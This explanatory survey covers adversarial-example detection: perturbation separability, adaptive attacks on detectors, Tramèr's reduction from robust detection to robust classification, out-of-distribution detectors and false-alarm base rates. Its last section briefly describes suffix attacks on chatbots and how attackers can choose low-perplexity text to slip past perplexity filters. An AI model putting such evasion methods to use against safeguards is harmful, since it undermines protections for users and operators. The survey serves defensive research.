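In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial perturbations without the images. They proved that for some networks, a linear classifier can identify the original image's class from a one-step perturbation.

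The proof starts with a two-layer ReLU network with random weights and two classes, f(x) = a · max(Wx, 0). Its gradient at x is WᵀDa, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, so it differs from the fixed vector Wᵀa only by leaving out the inactive neurons. If half the neurons are active, the inner product of the two vectors is about 1/2. Their lengths are about 0.71 and 1, so the angle between them is about 45°, whereas two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular. The attack moves inputs from one class along the gradient and inputs from the other against it, so whether a perturbation points along or against Wᵀa reveals the class.

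Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result for a ResNet-18 trained with a very small learning rate, which kept its weights near their initial values. A linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly and also worked on perturbations of test images. With a larger learning rate, the classifier no longer separated the perturbations perfectly, but they were still easier to classify than the images themselves. The same was true of PGD with 5, 10 or 100 steps. Zhang, Yu and colleagues concluded that the perturbations attacks add to the data have a distribution of their own.

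This supports detection only indirectly. The linear classifier separates perturbations by class, but does not separate attacked images from clean ones. A detector also receives only the sum of the image and the perturbation. CIFAR-10 colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so images vary by about 0.25 along a typical random direction such as Wᵀa. An attack of length 0.5 at 45° to this direction moves an image about 0.35 along it, or 1.4 standard deviations. That shift would be obvious in the average of a large batch of attacked images from one class. But if the variation is roughly Gaussian, about 8% of natural images lie at least that far from the mean in the same direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues say they have no straightforward way to use their finding for attack or defence.

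### When the attacker moves second

A detector built for a fixed attack solves an average-case problem, because it only has to be right about most of the inputs that this attack produces. In practice the attacker can choose the perturbation after the defender has fixed the detector, and can choose a different one for every input. The relevant error rate is then the share of natural inputs x for which

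some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the classifier wrong about x + δ and gets past the detector.

Detecting attacks is a worst-case problem. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the perturbations that fool the classifier, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can try 500 of them on each image. If each has an independent 1% chance of evading the detector, at least one will succeed for 99.3% of images. Many published detectors, including early statistical tests, failed once attackers took them into account, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) recounts.

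A defender might reply that evading the detector has a price. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *One Stone, Two Birds*, let the attacker choose Q from a set of permitted distributions and proved that for every choice,

error rate on attacked inputs ≤ error rate on natural inputs + d(P, Q)

Here d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs. The inputs that the classifier mislabels form one such set, so the inequality would still hold with d/2 in place of d. If the classifier mislabels 5% of natural inputs and d is 0.1, it mislabels at most 10% of attacked ones. An attacker who makes Q resemble P closely enough will therefore succeed less often. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why detectors based on the difference between distributions can withstand adaptive attacks.

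The theorem is correct, but a real detector doesn't measure d. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues point out that d is hard to estimate from samples, and they use MMD instead, with a similarity function based partly on a network's features. MMD can be tiny even when d is large. Suppose P covers the even-numbered points of a very fine grid and Q the odd-numbered ones. No input can come from both, so d is 2, its maximum, but any similarity function that changes slowly across the grid gives an MMD close to zero. An attacker may therefore be able to lower the MMD without making the attack less successful. The defence in *One Stone, Two Birds* also cleans suspicious inputs with a denoiser instead of discarding them, and reportedly outperformed earlier defences against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The theorem doesn't apply to MMD, so the evidence for this defence has to come from those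 experiments.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, related worst-case detection to robust classification. The proof treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. Such a detector is robust at a natural input x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it.

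Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something that the detector accepts, and output the label of that.
3. If there is nothing to find, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂, and the detector rejects x̂. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input first, but any input within ε/2 of x̂ is within ε of x, where the detector either rejects or gives the correct label. Any label the search finds is therefore correct. So if the detector is robust up to ε on 80% of natural inputs, the classifier is robust up to ε/2 on at least 80%.

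Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer of the two. If a detector accepts exactly the natural images, step 2 amounts to an ideal form of purification, since it replaces a rejected image with a nearby natural one.

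The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, the corresponding detector rejects any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If it accepted a wrongly labelled x̂ within ε of x, the classifier would also be wrong at the midpoint between them, which is only ε/2 from x. The detector also rejects natural images near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

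Tramèr used the result as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors. Most had reported only detection rates, so their robust accuracy with detection had to be estimated as at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

In 12 of the 14 cases, the reported figures implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows three detectors described earlier.

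| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier in 2021, at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The Mahalanobis figure would still be a record, because it implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the leading RobustBench entry has 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Tramèr attributes the implausible figures mainly to weak evaluation, as most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

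The detector from Yun and colleagues passes the same check when it protects an adversarially trained network. At a false positive rate of 5%, it stopped about 93% of adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255 on images the network originally classified correctly. If the network's clean accuracy was 85%, its robust accuracy with detection was 75% to 79%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255, so the claim is plausible, though unproven.

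Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because they come with a mathematical proof of their robustness. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% for perturbations up to 4/255 and 33% up to 8/255. A separate certified detector had 37% up to 8/255 and 32% up to 16/255. The classifier's accuracy at each perturbation size is therefore close to the detector's at twice that size, although better certified classifiers might exist if certification could take unlimited time.

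### What the reduction leaves open

The new classifier has to search a region with thousands of dimensions, which is impractical for a neural network, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier matched it. Tramèr doubts that this difference matters much, because robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computing power. The reduction needs no extra data, so a detector that passed a strong test could still be turned into a remarkably robust, if slow, classifier. The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. People presumably recognise slightly altered images correctly, so robust classifiers can exist, and so can the corresponding detectors.

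Detection is still easier in that it can handle perturbations twice as large at the same accuracy. This could matter a great deal where robust accuracy falls quickly as the allowed perturbation grows.

The theorem requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. The theorem also concerns decisions about single inputs, so it doesn't limit MMD tests that examine a whole batch. Nor does it cover detectors for one known attack or detectors for foreign images, which are usually much farther than ε from any training image.

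### Detectors for foreign images

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors designed mainly for images from outside the training distribution also catch attacks. They evaluated 16 detectors that use an already trained classifier's features, logits or probabilities. The attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detectors. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255, 11 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, 12 had an AUROC below 6%.

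The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors on ImageNet. The energy score depends on the size of the logits. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
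| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% |

As in the tests by Osada and colleagues, some detectors scored PGD-attacked images as more typical than natural ones, so several AUROCs are close to zero. Reversing the energy score would catch nearly all of these attacks, but the detector would then accept the low-confidence out-of-distribution images it was designed to reject.

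The Mahalanobis detector detected PGD almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on DeepFool, which stops near the decision boundary. So even without an adaptive attacker, attacked images aren't a single distribution that a detector can learn to recognise. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors do well on attacks or on natural shifts, but "rarely both".

Likelihood scores can fail to flag images from another dataset even when no attacker is involved. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A Gaussian model with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. The log-density of a vector is a constant minus half its squared length. Samples from the model have a squared length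 of about 3,072. Data with the same mean but half the variance would have a squared length of about 1,536, so its log-density would be higher by about 768, although the model would almost never produce such a sample.

A typicality test would easily catch this foreign data, because its vectors would have a length of about 39 instead of the normal 55. Yet in experiments by Osada and colleagues, a typicality test had an AUROC of only 51% on Carlini–Wagner attacks that stop at the decision boundary. A detector can therefore be very good at finding foreign data and useless at finding attacks. Conversely, a detector that looks only for the faint noise typical of PGD would accept a clean photograph of a giraffe.

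Detectors for foreign images are also vulnerable to attack. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) perturbed foreign images so that detectors would accept them, and natural images so that detectors would reject them. They used ten steps and a perturbation budget of just 1/255. One method they tested, Outlier Exposure, trains a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. With CIFAR-10 as the natural data, the attack raised the share of foreign images this method accepted by as much as 95.52 percentage points.

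Their method, ALOE, trains on perturbed versions of both the natural and the unrelated images, and it raised the AUROC under attack by up to 58.4% on CIFAR-10. This is adversarial training for a classifier that separates "natural" images from "foreign" ones, so detecting a distribution shift when there is an attacker is also a robust classification problem.

### Which side attacked images belong on

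Chen and colleagues count ordinary adversarial examples as in-distribution because a small perturbation doesn't change what an image shows. Grosse and colleagues place them outside the training distribution. The disagreement is partly about what "in-distribution" means, since an attacked image can show a familiar object and still have unusual noise, but it affects what a system should do. The best response to a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign is to recognise the sign, whereas rejection is the best available response to a photograph of an object the classifier has never seen. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) accordingly criticises earlier detectors for raising needless alarms about attacked images of familiar classes.

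A defender could reasonably consider rejecting an attacked image much better than mislabelling it when a person can check rejected inputs. But rejection also lets an attacker block legitimate inputs by perturbing them. The definition Tramèr uses counts such a rejection as a success for the detector, so even a detector that met it perfectly could let an attacker block inputs.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

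The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each one it catches. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 95 attacks in a million inputs and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. That is about one false alarm on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, too few to measure the rate reliably, so benchmarks of this size can't show that a detector is good enough for such a setting.

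Foreign inputs add to the problem if the same score detects both them and attacks. If one input in 100 is foreign and the detector catches 95% of those too, it raises another 9,500 alarms, or 100 for every attack it catches. These alarms are useful if the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs, but they make attacks harder to find.

The attacker also controls what share of inputs are attacks. Someone who sends thousands of attacked inputs from one account greatly raises the share for that account. A batch test such as MMD could then be more useful than judging each input separately, unless the attacker spreads the inputs over many accounts.

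### Detection in text

A language model gives every string of text a probability, so it provides a ready-made test for unnatural inputs. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher for less probable text and equals 20 if the model gives each successive word a probability of 1/20. Some automated attacks on chatbots add a string of symbols and word fragments to a request. These strings are so improbable that a limit on perplexity can catch them, but the limit may also reject harmless text with rare names, computer code or many typing errors.

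However, attacks can look natural. An attacker can replace a few words of a film review with common synonyms until a classifier mistakes praise for criticism, and the new review may be as probable as the original. An attacker can also favor low-perplexity text when searching for an attack.

Tramèr's reduction applies here too, with the number of replaced words as the distance. A detector that is robust to four replacements can be converted into a classifier that is robust to two. The search this requires can even be practical. A 50-word review with ten possible replacements for each word has only about 123,000 versions with up to two words changed, and a computer could run the detector on all of them.
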